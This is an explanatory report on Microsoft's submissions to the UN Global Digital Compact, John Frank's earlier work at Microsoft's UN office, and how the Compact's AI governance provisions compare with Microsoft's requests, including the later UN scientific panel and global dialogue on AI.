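# Microsoft's Input to the UN Global Digital Compact and John Frank's Part in It

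## What was the Global Digital Compact, and who spoke for Microsoft?

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology and artificial intelligence between United Nations member states. They adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on peace, development and reform of the UN. Diplomats spent about two years preparing the Compact and took comments from companies, including Microsoft, and from charities, engineers and academics. John Frank, a lawyer, had founded the Microsoft office that dealt with the UN, but he left the company before the written consultation on the Compact began.

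In the final text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments set themselves five objectives:

1. Close digital divides between and within countries. This takes in meaningful connectivity, which is internet access that people can afford and have the devices and skills to use, and digital public infrastructure, the shared systems such as digital identity and payments on which public services run.
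2. Widen access to the digital economy and its benefits.
3. Foster a safe and open online space that respects human rights. Here governments also pledged to support the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN-convened forum where governments and others discuss internet policy without negotiating binding decisions.
4. Advance fair and compatible ways of governing data, including cross-border data flows, the movement of data between countries, which some laws restrict by requiring local storage.
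5. Strengthen the international governance of AI.

For both data and AI, governments favoured interoperable rules, meaning national rules similar enough, or linked well enough, that complying in one country counts towards complying in another. The Compact does not cover military uses of technology.

The Compact has little legal force. The UN's library files it under resolution 79/1, *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Such a resolution is not a treaty, so parliaments don't ratify it and courts don't enforce it. Governments repeatedly use the word "commit" in the Compact, but they also wrote that they would carry it out while "respecting national policies and priorities", which gives each of them considerable discretion.

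Companies are not parties to the Compact, but governments invited them to endorse it voluntarily and asked the Secretary-General to publish the endorsements from December 2024. A United Nations list of endorsers dated 31 December 2024 includes two business bodies, the International Chamber of Commerce and the U.S. Council for International Business, but not Microsoft. The UN warns that some endorsements take time to appear, so Microsoft's absence at most suggests that it had not endorsed the Compact by then.

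### From proposal to adoption

In September 2020 governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a declaration whose promises included better digital cooperation. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, responded with a report called *Our Common Agenda*, which the Datasphere Initiative's *Global Digital Compact Consultations* (2023) dates to September 2021. In it he proposed that a Summit of the Future should agree on a Global Digital Compact. The proposal's origin was a little unusual for the UN. Komaitis (2024), in *The Global Digital Compact*, a review of the public submissions, pointed out that the idea had come from the Secretary-General's office and not from member states.

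Governments soon took charge. In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden to lead the talks as co-facilitators, the diplomats who chair the meetings and draft the text. Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later.

Meanwhile, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran a written consultation, which was open until 30 April 2023 according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* overview. Komaitis counted 178 papers, one of them a duplicate. The co-facilitators held eight thematic sessions, or "deep dives", between 27 March and 14 June 2023, on subjects from connectivity to AI. In May, Guterres published a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), setting out his own view of what the Compact should contain. The co-facilitators published a short issues paper on 1 September.

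In April 2023, respondents had little more to go on than the headings in *Our Common Agenda*, because there was no draft yet and the brief had not come out.

Drafting proper began in 2024. The co-facilitators issued an outline in February, under the name "structural elements", and on 1 April they circulated the zero draft, the first full negotiating text, as IISD (2024) reported. Government delegations began their first reading on 12 April. From there the text moved quickly:

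- 15 May: the co-facilitators released revision 1, the subject of Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024).
- 26 June: this is the date on revision 2, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024).
- By 15 July: revision 3 was in circulation, since ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, explained its wording in ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024).
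- 28 August: an unofficial copy of revision 4 became public.

The co-facilitators tried to settle revision 3 through a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a government objects, and then only the passages it objects to reopen. Governments objected in July, and the talks resumed. More than ten states broke silence at some point before the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024).

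On the last day, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN shall not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact together by consensus.

### Who could comment and who decided

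UN officials and diplomats describe the Compact as the product of a multistakeholder approach, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part in making policy alongside governments. Governments made the decisions, and the other groups could comment. When Anna Karin Eneström, the Swedish co-facilitator, presented the zero draft on 5 April 2024, she called the Compact an intergovernmental agreement and added that digital cooperation would work only if everyone else was involved (Digital Watch transcript, *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*, 2024).

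In their invitation to the first session on the zero draft, Eneström and Milambo (2024), the latter Zambia's ambassador, gave priority to groups and coalitions, with three minutes each. Individual companies could speak afterwards, "as time permits", for two minutes each with a mechanical cut-off. They were competing with many others, as the co-facilitators had by then received over 550 inputs, representing more than 6,000 entities.

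The sessions were also awkwardly timed, shortly before new drafts appeared. On 21 June, Gabriel Delsol of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an international trade body for technology firms, was still commenting on revision 1. CCIA (2024) complained that a new draft was imminent and that outsiders had not seen it. Revision 2 is dated 26 June. When Delsol spoke for CCIA again on 22 August, he addressed revision 3, and revision 4 appeared within the week.

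Governments negotiated alone between those two meetings. DNSRF, a research group that follows internet governance, sharply criticizes the whole consultation method in its commentary *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), describing a series of two-minute statements with no debate. (DNSRF dates the previous round of consultation to May, overlooking the June session, but this does not affect its criticism.) A company that wanted to comment on a particular clause in July or August would have had to raise it with a friendly government.

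### From John Frank to Chris Sharrock

Frank led Microsoft's UN office from March 2020. He had joined the company as a senior attorney in 1994, run legal affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and later headed the team that dealt with the European Union. His last title at Microsoft was Vice President of United Nations Affairs and International Organizations, and he reported to the company's president, Brad Smith. These details come from his next employer, the DNA-sequencing company Illumina (2022), which announced on 11 April 2022 that he would join as chief public affairs officer on 18 April.

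By June, his successor was Chris Sharrock, a former British civil servant. *Who's who in #globaldev* (Ainsworth, 2022), a round-up of that month's appointments in international development, listed Sharrock as Microsoft's new vice president for UN affairs and international organizations. He still held the post in September 2024.

Frank had left Microsoft a year before the company submitted its main paper on the Compact, in April 2023. He had also left before the written consultation opened. Komaitis dates the opening to June 2022, though the earliest paper on the UN's list is from May. Only the proposal for the Compact, in *Our Common Agenda*, came while he was at the company. He has no known comments on the Compact, and his known remarks on the UN and digital policy date from 2020 and 2021. None of the submissions described below should be attributed to him.

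Microsoft listed Ben Wallis, a director of technology policy, as the contact for its paper on the Compact. He may also have been an author, though Microsoft did not identify him as one.

### What Microsoft sent in

The main document is the April 2023 paper *Microsoft's Input to the Global Digital Compact Consultation*. It covers each of the seven areas that Guterres had listed in *Our Common Agenda*, from connecting schools to regulating AI, and adds an eighth on multistakeholder cooperation (Microsoft, 2023). Komaitis found that only 25 of the 178 papers dealt with all the issues. For each area, Microsoft proposed principles that everybody should follow and commitments to put them into practice, as the UN had asked. Microsoft called the paper an "initial contribution" and said it looked forward to further discussion.

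The Internet Governance Coalition, an industry group, also submitted a joint paper that month. It listed Microsoft as a member, together with Amazon, Google, Meta, AT&T, Disney and others. A joint paper is weaker evidence of what any one member wanted, since a dozen companies had to accept it.

Microsoft wrote its next input for the Pact, not the Compact. It was for a separate consultation with different co-facilitators (Germany and Namibia), before the Pact's zero draft. Microsoft commented chapter by chapter, and the chapter on science, technology and digital cooperation covers much of the same subject matter as the Compact, although Microsoft never mentions the Compact by name.

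The Pact paper is undated. It links to a Microsoft web page of 16 November 2023, so it cannot be earlier than that. The UN SDG Action Campaign (2023) told contributors to send their proposals by 31 December. If Microsoft met the deadline, the paper dates from the last six weeks of 2023. Microsoft also wrote of the Pact's development "through the first half of 2024" as still to come, which fits that date.

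Searches for 2024 turn up no Microsoft comment, written or spoken, on the Compact's outline, zero draft or revisions. Microsoft's *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* paper has a file name that describes it as inputs to a "Zero Draft", but it concerns the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process on digital policy. Every Microsoft text that bears on the Compact's negotiation therefore predates the first full draft, and shows what the company wanted in general, not how it reacted to particular wording.

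### "The only private sector participant"

Sharrock describes a much busier year. In September 2024, shortly before the summit, Sharrock wrote in *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly* that Microsoft was proud to be "the only private sector participant" to have given its views at every opportunity open to stakeholders, the UN's word for interested parties. Below are the opportunities in the chronology on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page, plus the written consultation, each with any Microsoft input found in the public record.

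| Date | Opening for companies | Microsoft input found |
|---|---|---|
| To 30 April 2023 | Written consultation | Own paper and joint industry paper, April 2023 |
| 3 and 10 February 2023 | General consultations | None |
| 27 March to 14 June 2023 | Eight thematic sessions | None |
| 13 February and 1 March 2024 | Online consultations, the second on the outline | None |
| To 8 March 2024 | Written comments on the outline | None |
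| 24 April 2024 | Online session on the zero draft | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Online session, six days after revision 1 | None |
| 21 June 2024 | Online session, five days before revision 2 | None |
| 22 August 2024 | Online session on revision 3 | None |

Counting each meeting and each written call separately, there were eighteen opportunities to contribute, and a Microsoft text survives for one of them. This does little to support Sharrock, but it is also weak evidence against him, because most of the opportunities were meetings, the chronology doesn't list speakers, and a company could speak for two minutes without publishing anything.

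Even written comments were slow to appear online. On 11 March 2024 Gaballa, in *Internet Society's Feedback on the GDC Structural Elements*, sent her organisation's comments to a mailing list because the UN's site did not yet show them. A month later the co-facilitators wrote that all submissions were online, though a paper may since have become unavailable. Sharrock ran the team and would have known whether it arrived.

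He was less able to know that no other business had done the same. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, the official list of papers from 2022 and 2023, includes Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Intel, Cloudflare, Kaspersky and the LEGO Group. Google, Amazon and Meta were also in the Internet Governance Coalition, so at the written stage they did the same as Microsoft. The International Chamber of Commerce is on the list twice.

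CCIA, the trade association, has the better-documented record for 2024. It sent written comments on the outline on 8 March and had a speaker at the April, June and August sessions. However, it is not on the list for 2022 and 2023, and Sharrock may have been thinking only of individual companies.

No complete record has emerged for Microsoft or any rival. Sharrock's claim may well be true, particularly if he wasn't counting the meetings of February 2023. He seems not to have been, since he described the Compact as the work of "the better part of the last eighteen months". For now, the claim rests on his word, and checking it would require the recordings of sixteen meetings.

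## What did John Frank say about the UN and digital policy?

Frank left a small public record from his two years at the UN office. He wrote two posts for Microsoft's main policy blog, on 17 September 2020 and 28 April 2021. The rest of the record consists of interviews, panel remarks and a white paper he contributed to. He argued that companies should help governments solve global problems, that the UN should lead the effort to get everyone online, and that states should build on the cyber norms they had already agreed. No statement by him on AI governance at the UN has been found. Some of his wording reappeared in Microsoft's April 2023 paper on the Compact.

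### The case for an office at the UN

Frank published the Microsoft post *Our interconnected world requires collective action* on 17 September 2020, the week the General Assembly opened. He admitted in it that the new office had drawn "a few puzzled expressions". He explained that problems such as public health, cybersecurity and terrorist content online need both cooperation among governments and projects that include companies and civil society. His example was the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of principles that President Macron of France launched in 2018 and that governments, companies and charities can sign.

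The seven priorities he listed for the office were human rights, the environment, democracy and "cyberpeace", jobs and growth, education, broadband, and better technology for the UN's own organisations; AI was not among them.

Frank gave a more practical reason in a question-and-answer piece that Microsoft published in early October 2020. He said that companies "ought to be showing up" to work on projects as well as to talk about policy, and that Microsoft had the staff to carry projects out. For example, his team was talking to the office of the President of the General Assembly about how to run the Assembly almost entirely online during the pandemic. "We're not a government; we don't pretend to be," he said, adding that Microsoft was not invited to some things. He believed that no other company had set up such an office.

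He also acknowledged that Microsoft had an interest of its own. Microsoft's *Climate change, the digital divide and public health* reports that he told a virtual panel during the General Assembly of September 2021 that "multilateralism matters to global business" and that a more successful UN would be "good for us". He didn't explain how. One obvious link is that Microsoft sells the kind of technology he wanted UN organisations to use more of. He didn't discuss in any of these remarks how the office would keep policy work apart from sales.

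In the September 2020 post, Frank also called for reform of global institutions. He wrote that a series of crises had exposed how fragile they were and that the need for reform was clear, but that governments had not agreed on solutions. He proposed no solutions and named no institution, asking only for more inclusive and effective global governance. Governments adopted the UN's anniversary declaration, which led to *Our Common Agenda*, that same month, so calls for reform were not unusual in New York at the time.

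### The Roadmap and a cyber treaty

Frank went into more detail on digital policy in an interview with the U.S. Council for International Business (USCIB). He was on the council's board, according to *Mr John Frank*, a short biography from the Internet Governance Forum. The interview is undated but clearly from 2020. It probably came before the September post, because Frank listed six priorities for his team, not yet seven.

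The interviewer asked about the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan Guterres had issued in June 2020 with eight areas for action, including connectivity, human rights and digital security. Frank supported the plan and said it embraced the multistakeholder approach that Microsoft and USCIB had advocated for years. He hoped for ambitious progress in carrying it out. His priorities for countries still building their networks were affordable broadband, human rights, a free and open internet, and the skills to keep it secure.

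He also said that appointing a UN technology envoy would be "a welcome step". The envoy's office later collected Microsoft's paper on the Compact.

Microsoft was co-champion of the section on digital trust and security in that year's round tables, where the UN, companies and others discussed digital cooperation. Frank described the work in general terms, as a way to broaden understanding of how trust and security depend on each other.

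His answer on a cyber treaty is more revealing. The interviewer said that USCIB's members were worried about efforts by Russia, China and others to obtain a binding UN treaty on cybersecurity. How, she asked, could business build support for "our view" that such a treaty risked doing more harm than good? Frank did not endorse that view. He set out an order of work instead:

1. Help more countries to take a full part in cybersecurity policy. Frank thought this was the clearest message from the Open-Ended Working Group, the UN's talks on the subject.
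2. Build on principles that governments have already agreed, and turn them into more concrete norms and practices.
3. "And then, we can evaluate how to approach new legal instruments."

Frank cited the Paris Call, which by then had 78 states and nearly 1,000 other signatories, as evidence that voluntary principles attract support. His answer postpones a treaty without ruling one out. For the near future, this is much the same as what USCIB wanted, since nobody would negotiate a treaty until the first two steps were well advanced. But Frank avoided saying that binding rules were wrong in principle, and in his September post he called for "clear rules of the road for state actors in cyberspace".

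### Counting users instead of coverage

Frank's most developed argument was about internet access. On 27 April 2021 the General Assembly held its first high-level debate on connectivity and digital cooperation, at which more than 70 countries spoke. Frank represented Microsoft on a panel about ending the digital divide by 2030, and published his conclusions the next day in Microsoft's *Human-centered connectivity at the United Nations*.

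He argued that governments should judge success by how many people use the internet and benefit from it, and not by maps showing where a network reaches. People can live within range of a network and still be offline because they can't afford the service, have no suitable device or lack the skills. If governments and lenders look only at coverage, Frank wrote, they spend too much of their time and money on infrastructure. He gave these figures:

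- 2.5 to 3 billion people were connected to broadband and could afford to use it.
- Another 2.5 to 3.5 billion had access to a connection but could not afford to use it.
- The remaining billion had no connection at all.

He added that, according to experts at the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, the "usage gap" was six times as large as the "coverage gap". This doesn't fit his other figures, in which people who could not afford a connection outnumber those with no network by about three to one. The two estimates may use different definitions, but in both, many more people had a network within reach and didn't use it than had no network at all. Frank also cited an index by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, which found men 14% more likely than women to have internet access.

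Microsoft published a white paper, *Closing the Digital Divide*, for the occasion. Its seven listed contributors include Frank and Ben Wallis, later the contact for the company's paper on the Compact. Frank signed the foreword with Vickie Robinson, who ran Airband, Microsoft's broadband programme. Edwards, Frank and colleagues (2021) divided connectivity into three parts: access to affordable connections and devices, readiness in the form of digital skills, and applications such as education and health care. They wanted the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, to lead work on agreed measures of how widely and how equally people use broadband. They also backed action in line with the Roadmap.

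Some of the paper's advice suited Microsoft. Counting users is a natural measure for a company that sells software and online services, which earn nothing from a network nobody uses. The contributors called their approach "technology-agnostic", but they warned against putting mobile technology first and asked governments to set aside more radio spectrum for use without a licence. Airband relied partly on such spectrum, in the form of unused television frequencies. Microsoft's interest doesn't make the argument about usage wrong, and Frank's figures support it reasonably well.

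In his post, Frank called the UN "an essential body to lead this multi-stakeholder cooperation" because of its central role in global problems and its power to bring people together. Edwards and colleagues were more specific about that leadership in the white paper. They looked to the UN for ideas and advocacy, and to international financing institutions for leadership on funding. They did not propose that the UN regulate networks or pay for them.

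### AI and *Our Common Agenda*

Frank had spoken about AI before he moved to New York. In January 2020, while still in charge of EU affairs, he discussed facial recognition on a podcast with the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank. Microsoft's *Listen Brussels Bytes podcast featuring John Frank* (2020) reports his view that facial recognition needs regulation because of bias and the risk of mass surveillance, but that Europe should consider it case by case instead of banning every use. A year earlier, he had given the opening address at an AI exhibition in Helsinki, according to the conference programme (2019) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

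Microsoft's EU policy blog also lists posts by him on AI from September 2018 and on facial recognition from September 2019. The blog gives his title as Vice President for UN Affairs, which could mislead readers because he did not yet have that job when he wrote them. The UN Foundation's *John Frank*, a biography from his UN years, lists AI ethics as part of his European work. It describes his UN team as focused on digital access, the environment, and computer and data science for UN agencies.

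Frank's UN record is therefore about connectivity, cyber norms and data. The 2021 white paper mentions AI once, alongside 5G, as a technology that could help connect people if there were safeguards for human rights. Frank came closest to discussing AI on 21 September 2021, in an online debate about digital technology and data that Microsoft hosted. According to Microsoft's report of the event, he said that all people have a stake in having their values shape how their society develops. He had made a similar point on the podcast, saying that society would not accept technology that failed to reflect its values. These remarks are too general to show what he would have wanted the Compact to include on AI.

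Frank's one known remark connected with *Our Common Agenda* is from a September 2021 interview with GZERO Media, which works in partnership with Microsoft. The interview, *GDP should reflect cost of polluting planet, says Microsoft's John Frank*, was about the report's proposal to look beyond GDP when measuring growth. Frank called for a common international standard for measuring carbon, with a ledger that would let companies trace emissions through their supply chains.

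### What Microsoft repeated in 2023

The last chapter of the April 2023 paper covers multistakeholder cooperation and opens with sentences very similar to those in Frank's September 2020 post.

| Wording in both texts | September 2020 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "can only be addressed effectively through" multistakeholder action | Applied to "the big challenges facing society" | Applied to "the most pressing global challenges" |
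| "civil society and private sector organizations to collaborate on solutions" | Needed together with cooperation among governments | The same, with a mention of their "perspectives, ideas, and resources" |
| "the most significant transformations since the UN was established" | The advent of the internet | The advent of the internet "and the use of digital technologies" |

Because three such matches appear close together and in the same order, whoever drafted the chapter almost certainly worked from the 2020 post or from a text that shared its wording. The new phrase in the first row also has a precedent in Frank's April 2021 post, where he wrote of "the most pressing global challenges."

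This doesn't show that Frank wrote the paper. He had left a year earlier, and Microsoft named no author. The sentences were also in general use at the company. Frank gave USCIB a nearly identical version of the first two, and his October 2020 question-and-answer piece repeats another sentence from that interview, calling the UN office "the next natural step". His team seems to have kept a stock of approved wording, which any colleague could have reused. Wallis is one possible link, since he had a part in both the 2021 and 2023 papers.

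The chapter also differs from what Frank had said. He had called for reform of global institutions, while Microsoft made a milder request for transparency and inclusiveness, which it said businesses should practise too. The company also praised the IGF at length. When the USCIB interviewer brought up that forum in 2020, Frank did not mention it in his reply.

Microsoft supported the IGF before Frank took his UN job, and most of what he said at the UN was already company policy. In September 2019, while he was still in Brussels, Microsoft (2019) responded to a report by the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of advisers to Guterres whose work led to the Roadmap. The company backed "IGF Plus", a plan to strengthen the forum, and asked the UN to fund it properly. It welcomed the panel's view that multistakeholder cooperation should be central, and it supported affordable internet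 access for everyone by 2030. It also made an early version of the argument about usage, complaining that official maps of American broadband overlooked millions of people without access and should take account of actual use. On AI, it cautioned the UN that fixing audit and certification schemes at that stage "may be premature".

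## What did Microsoft want on AI governance and the UN's role, and what was agreed?

Microsoft wanted each government to regulate AI through its own laws, with those laws compatible enough for a company to sell the same system in many countries. It saw the UN as a place to bring people together, not as a regulator. In the Compact, governments accepted much of this in general terms. They left out Microsoft's most specific request, that a system certified as safe in one country could qualify as safe in another. They also promised a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which Microsoft had asked for in its two papers.

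### Three tests for AI regulation

In 2019 Microsoft warned the UN against fixing certification schemes for AI too early. By April 2023, five months after its partner OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was asking for laws. Microsoft wrote that AI needed "new rules of the road", that some organisations would not behave responsibly of their own accord, and that countries should decide on protections through democratic lawmaking. It proposed three tests for such laws but gave no examples, so the examples below are this report's own.

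1. **Risk-based.** Regulators should concentrate on the most dangerous uses. Software that helps to run a power grid would face strict checks, and software that sorts holiday photos would face hardly any.
2. **Outcomes-focused.** The law should state what a company must achieve and leave the method open. For instance, it could forbid a recruitment tool to reject women more often than equally qualified men, without prescribing how the developer tests for this.
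3. **Adaptable and aligned with international norms and standards**, including the OECD's. If two countries base their transparency rules on the OECD's AI principles, a company can prepare much the same documents for both.

Microsoft defended the second test by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed instructions to stay useful. That is a fair point, but rules without them are harder to enforce. An inspector can easily see whether a company ran a required test, while judging whether a recruitment tool treats women fairly takes measurement and argument, often after the harm has happened.

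That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went into more detail in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*. He proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity, water or traffic. Operators would have to build in fail-safe systems, test them regularly, and run the AI only in licensed data centres. The brakes fit the tests well, but the licences fit the second test less well because they dictate how a company operates. They would also probably favour firms that already own large data centres, as Microsoft does.

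### Human control and recognition across borders

Microsoft's later paper on the Pact repeated the three tests and added a fourth principle, human control, which it covered in one sentence: "AI should remain under control." Smith had been clearer in June, when he wrote that people must be able to oversee machines effectively and that those who design and operate them must answer for the results.

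The other addition was a global framework to connect national rules, so that certification in one jurisdiction would count in another. The sentence proposing this is almost word for word from Smith's chapter, where he was writing about a voluntary code for the G7 countries, India and Indonesia, not the UN.

Smith named the main parts of such a system: international standards, a way for developers to attest that they meet them, and mutual recognition of the results. In practice it might work like this:

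1. Governments agree on what "safe" means for a particular kind of system, and on how to test it.
2. The developer shows that its system meets the standard. Smith wrote of developers attesting to this themselves, but certification usually involves an independent assessor.
3. The first country certifies a particular version for a particular use.
4. The second country accepts the certificate without repeating the tests. It keeps the right to withdraw acceptance if new evidence appears.
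5. Both countries share reports of faults and accidents.

Smith's precedent was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose common safety standards allow an airliner to fly between Brussels and New York without a refit. AI has no treaty or minimum standards equivalent to aviation's. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires countries to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness, provided that the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum.

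AI models are also harder to certify. Developers update them often, and customers put the same model to many uses, so certifying a model for translation does little to show whether it is fit to give medical advice. Countries disagree about discrimination and political speech, which some treat as questions of safety. And if one country certified too readily, developers would have a reason to go there first. A country that accepts another's certificates therefore has to trust that country's assessors as well as its rules.

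There is still no agreement on how to test AI. Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, told a panel that firms and institutions test it in different ways, according to Renaissance Numérique's *Towards a global cooperation around AI safety* (2025). At a session in February 2026, Guterres said that if countries agreed on how to test systems and measure risk, a start-up in New Delhi could expand worldwide using shared benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

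### What Microsoft asked of the UN

Frank had wanted the UN to lead by bringing governments, companies and others together, and Microsoft kept to that view in both papers. It asked for four things:

- **Convening.** The UN should combine cooperation among governments with the ideas and resources of companies and civil society.
- **A strong IGF.** Microsoft valued the forum as a place to form consensus views that others could then use in making policy. It welcomed the forum's new Leadership Panel, partly because the panel could bring in money, and promised to keep donating.
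- **Less work in silos.** UN agencies and other international organisations should coordinate better. For example, officials who want to use digital services in their own sectors should work with those responsible for internet connections.
- **A place for companies.** This was to apply to the drafting of the Compact and the Pact as well as to later work.

Neither paper proposed a new UN regulator or a new UN body for AI. Microsoft came closest when it welcomed the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres had already appointed.

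Microsoft made bolder proposals elsewhere. In June 2023, Smith suggested that high-risk AI might need additional international regulatory agencies modeled on ICAO. In October, Microsoft supported a coordinated global licensing regime for the most advanced models, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. At an IGF session that month, covered in Digital Watch's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023), it also cited ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate research, as possible models.

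The April paper predates all this, but the Pact paper came afterwards and still included no proposal for an agency or licence. Microsoft did not explain why. It may have thought that the G7 would move faster, or that a UN agency would give too much influence to governments it distrusted, but no evidence confirms either explanation.

### What governments agreed

The paragraph numbers below refer to the Compact as annexed to resolution 79/1. "Met" means that governments accepted the idea, not that they have carried it out.

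| Microsoft's request | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based rules | A "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" (paragraph 50) | Met |
| Outcomes-focused rules | Nothing | Absent |
| Alignment with international standards | A call for standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards (58), with no mention of the OECD's AI principles | Partly met |
| Human control | "Robust human oversight" of AI systems (55) | Met |
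| Interoperable AI governance | Support for interoperability through shared best practices and common understanding (55) | Partly met |
| Recognition of another country's safety certificate | Nothing | Absent |
| AI skills and access for poorer countries | Partnerships on training, computing power, data and open models (60 to 62), and a search for voluntary funding (63) | Met |
| A strong IGF | Recognition as the "primary multi-stakeholder platform" on internet governance (28), and a pledge of support (29) | Met |
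| Less work in silos | A request for the Secretary-General to propose a coordinating office, in the follow-up section | Partly met |
| A place for companies | A dialogue open to "all relevant stakeholders" (56), on terms set by governments after consultation (57) | Partly met |

The coordinating office, built from the technology envoy's office, opened in January 2025. It can help agencies work together, but the panel and the dialogue are two more processes for the UN to coordinate.

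Governments changed several of these passages considerably during the talks. The comparison below starts with the UN's zero draft of April 2024, followed by revision 1 in May and revision 2 in June.

| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI | Yearly dialogue of experts from companies, civil society, academia and government | Yearly contact group of government experts | Yearly dialogue of governments, with outside input | Dialogue of governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
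| Scientific panel | Report every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Reports, no timetable | Annual reports | No timetable |
| Compatible AI rules | Interoperability, and harmonised norms, safety standards and risk management | Interoperable norms, safety standards and risk management | As in revision 1 | Shared best practices and common understanding |
| AI fund | $100 million at launch in 2025 | $100 million at launch in 2025 | A fund, no amount | Options for voluntary finance |
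| Review of the Compact | Every two years from the 80th session of the Assembly | 81st session | 82nd session | 82nd session |

The third row matters most for Microsoft's certification idea. Common safety standards would let one country trust another's certificate, but governments went from harmonising them, to making them interoperable, to exchanging good practice. Exchanging good practice doesn't require any country to accept anyone else's test results.

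Companies fared better in the dialogue. They had seats in April, lost them in May, could send comments in June and were participants again by September. There is no sign that Microsoft brought this about.

Governments first described the UN's role in supporting AI governance as "central", then tried "vital" and "critical", and settled on "important" in paragraph 54. But they also added "shaping" to the list of things the UN would do, which goes a little beyond the convening that Microsoft had in mind.

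Microsoft also published a book on the subject, introduced in its *Global governance* (2024). It named four international functions: monitoring and managing global risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus and improving access to resources. The Compact touches on all four but is weakest on managing risks, because the panel can assess a danger but no one is responsible for acting on the assessment.

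### Too much power for governments, or for companies?

Critics objected to the Compact from two directions. *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) collects seven responses from researchers, campaigners, an investor and a politician.

Komaitis, who had earlier reviewed the consultation papers, argued that the debate on the internet's future would now move "deeper into the UN machine". He wrote that nobody knew what the new bodies would do, only that they would be inside the UN, where companies and civil society have less say. He added that China and the G77, a coalition of developing countries, had pressed for a more state-driven approach.

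Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, also warned that some governments wanted to keep everyone else out. But she considered the Compact's commitments to multistakeholder internet governance a positive step that still had to be tested in practice.

Later events proved Komaitis only partly right. The dialogue admits non-governmental participants, and the IGF became permanent in December 2025, which would be unlikely if governments were trying to replace it. But he was right about where the new work would take place and who would set its terms.

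The opposite complaint concerns a clause that asks technology companies to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks". Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which rates companies, read it as asking the industry to regulate itself when it has little incentive to do so well. Lauren Compere of Boston Common Asset Management, an investment firm, thought governments and civil society should lead instead. The clause tells companies to consult governments and others and to commit to auditable public reports, but it doesn't require anyone's approval, and the Compact sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

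Both still welcomed the Compact overall. Rydzak saw it as a way to put pressure on companies, and Compere expected investors to hold companies to account more easily once they could all cite the same global standard.

The two objections are compatible. Governments kept control of the new AI bodies, while the Compact's demands on companies remained voluntary.

### The panel and the dialogue in 2025 and 2026

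Diplomats spent much of 2025 working out details the Compact had left open. A draft of 17 July from the United Nations (2025) provided for a panel of forty members and limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. On 26 August the General Assembly established the panel by consensus in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The same resolution set up the dialogue.

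Panel members serve for three years from 2026 and produce an annual summary that CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can set out evidence about a risk but don't tell governments which law to pass. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that more than 2,600 people applied and that members serve in a personal capacity. By 20 February 2026 the Assembly had confirmed Guterres's forty nominees, who have since delivered a first report.

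The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, and its subjects include the interoperability of AI rules, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). The first full meeting was in July 2026. In the opening session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the organisers spoke of thousands of participants and four thematic clusters. Near the end, governments and other participants compared the results of the discussions in a joint plenary, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

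This forum for exchanging views was the kind of UN meeting Microsoft had asked for. It has not produced a system for recognising certificates.

Campaigners at the Global Digital Justice Forum had asked for a different design, with the dialogue part of, or closely tied to, existing processes such as the IGF, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. Microsoft had a similar worry about duplication, and during the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society it asked for closer alignment between the older UN processes and the new ones. It also disputed the claim that the world had a deficit of AI governance, pointing to work already under way at the UN, the G7 and the OECD.

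Microsoft has publicly supported the panel. In 2025, Crampton wrote in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* that the company continued to support the UN as it set the panel up. Smith went further at the session in February 2026. According to Digital Watch, he called the creation of the UN one of humanity's greatest accomplishments of the twentieth century and argued that people often disagree about solutions because they lack a common understanding of the problem. A scientific panel is a sensible response to that, and it demands little of a company like Microsoft because it cannot prescribe rules.

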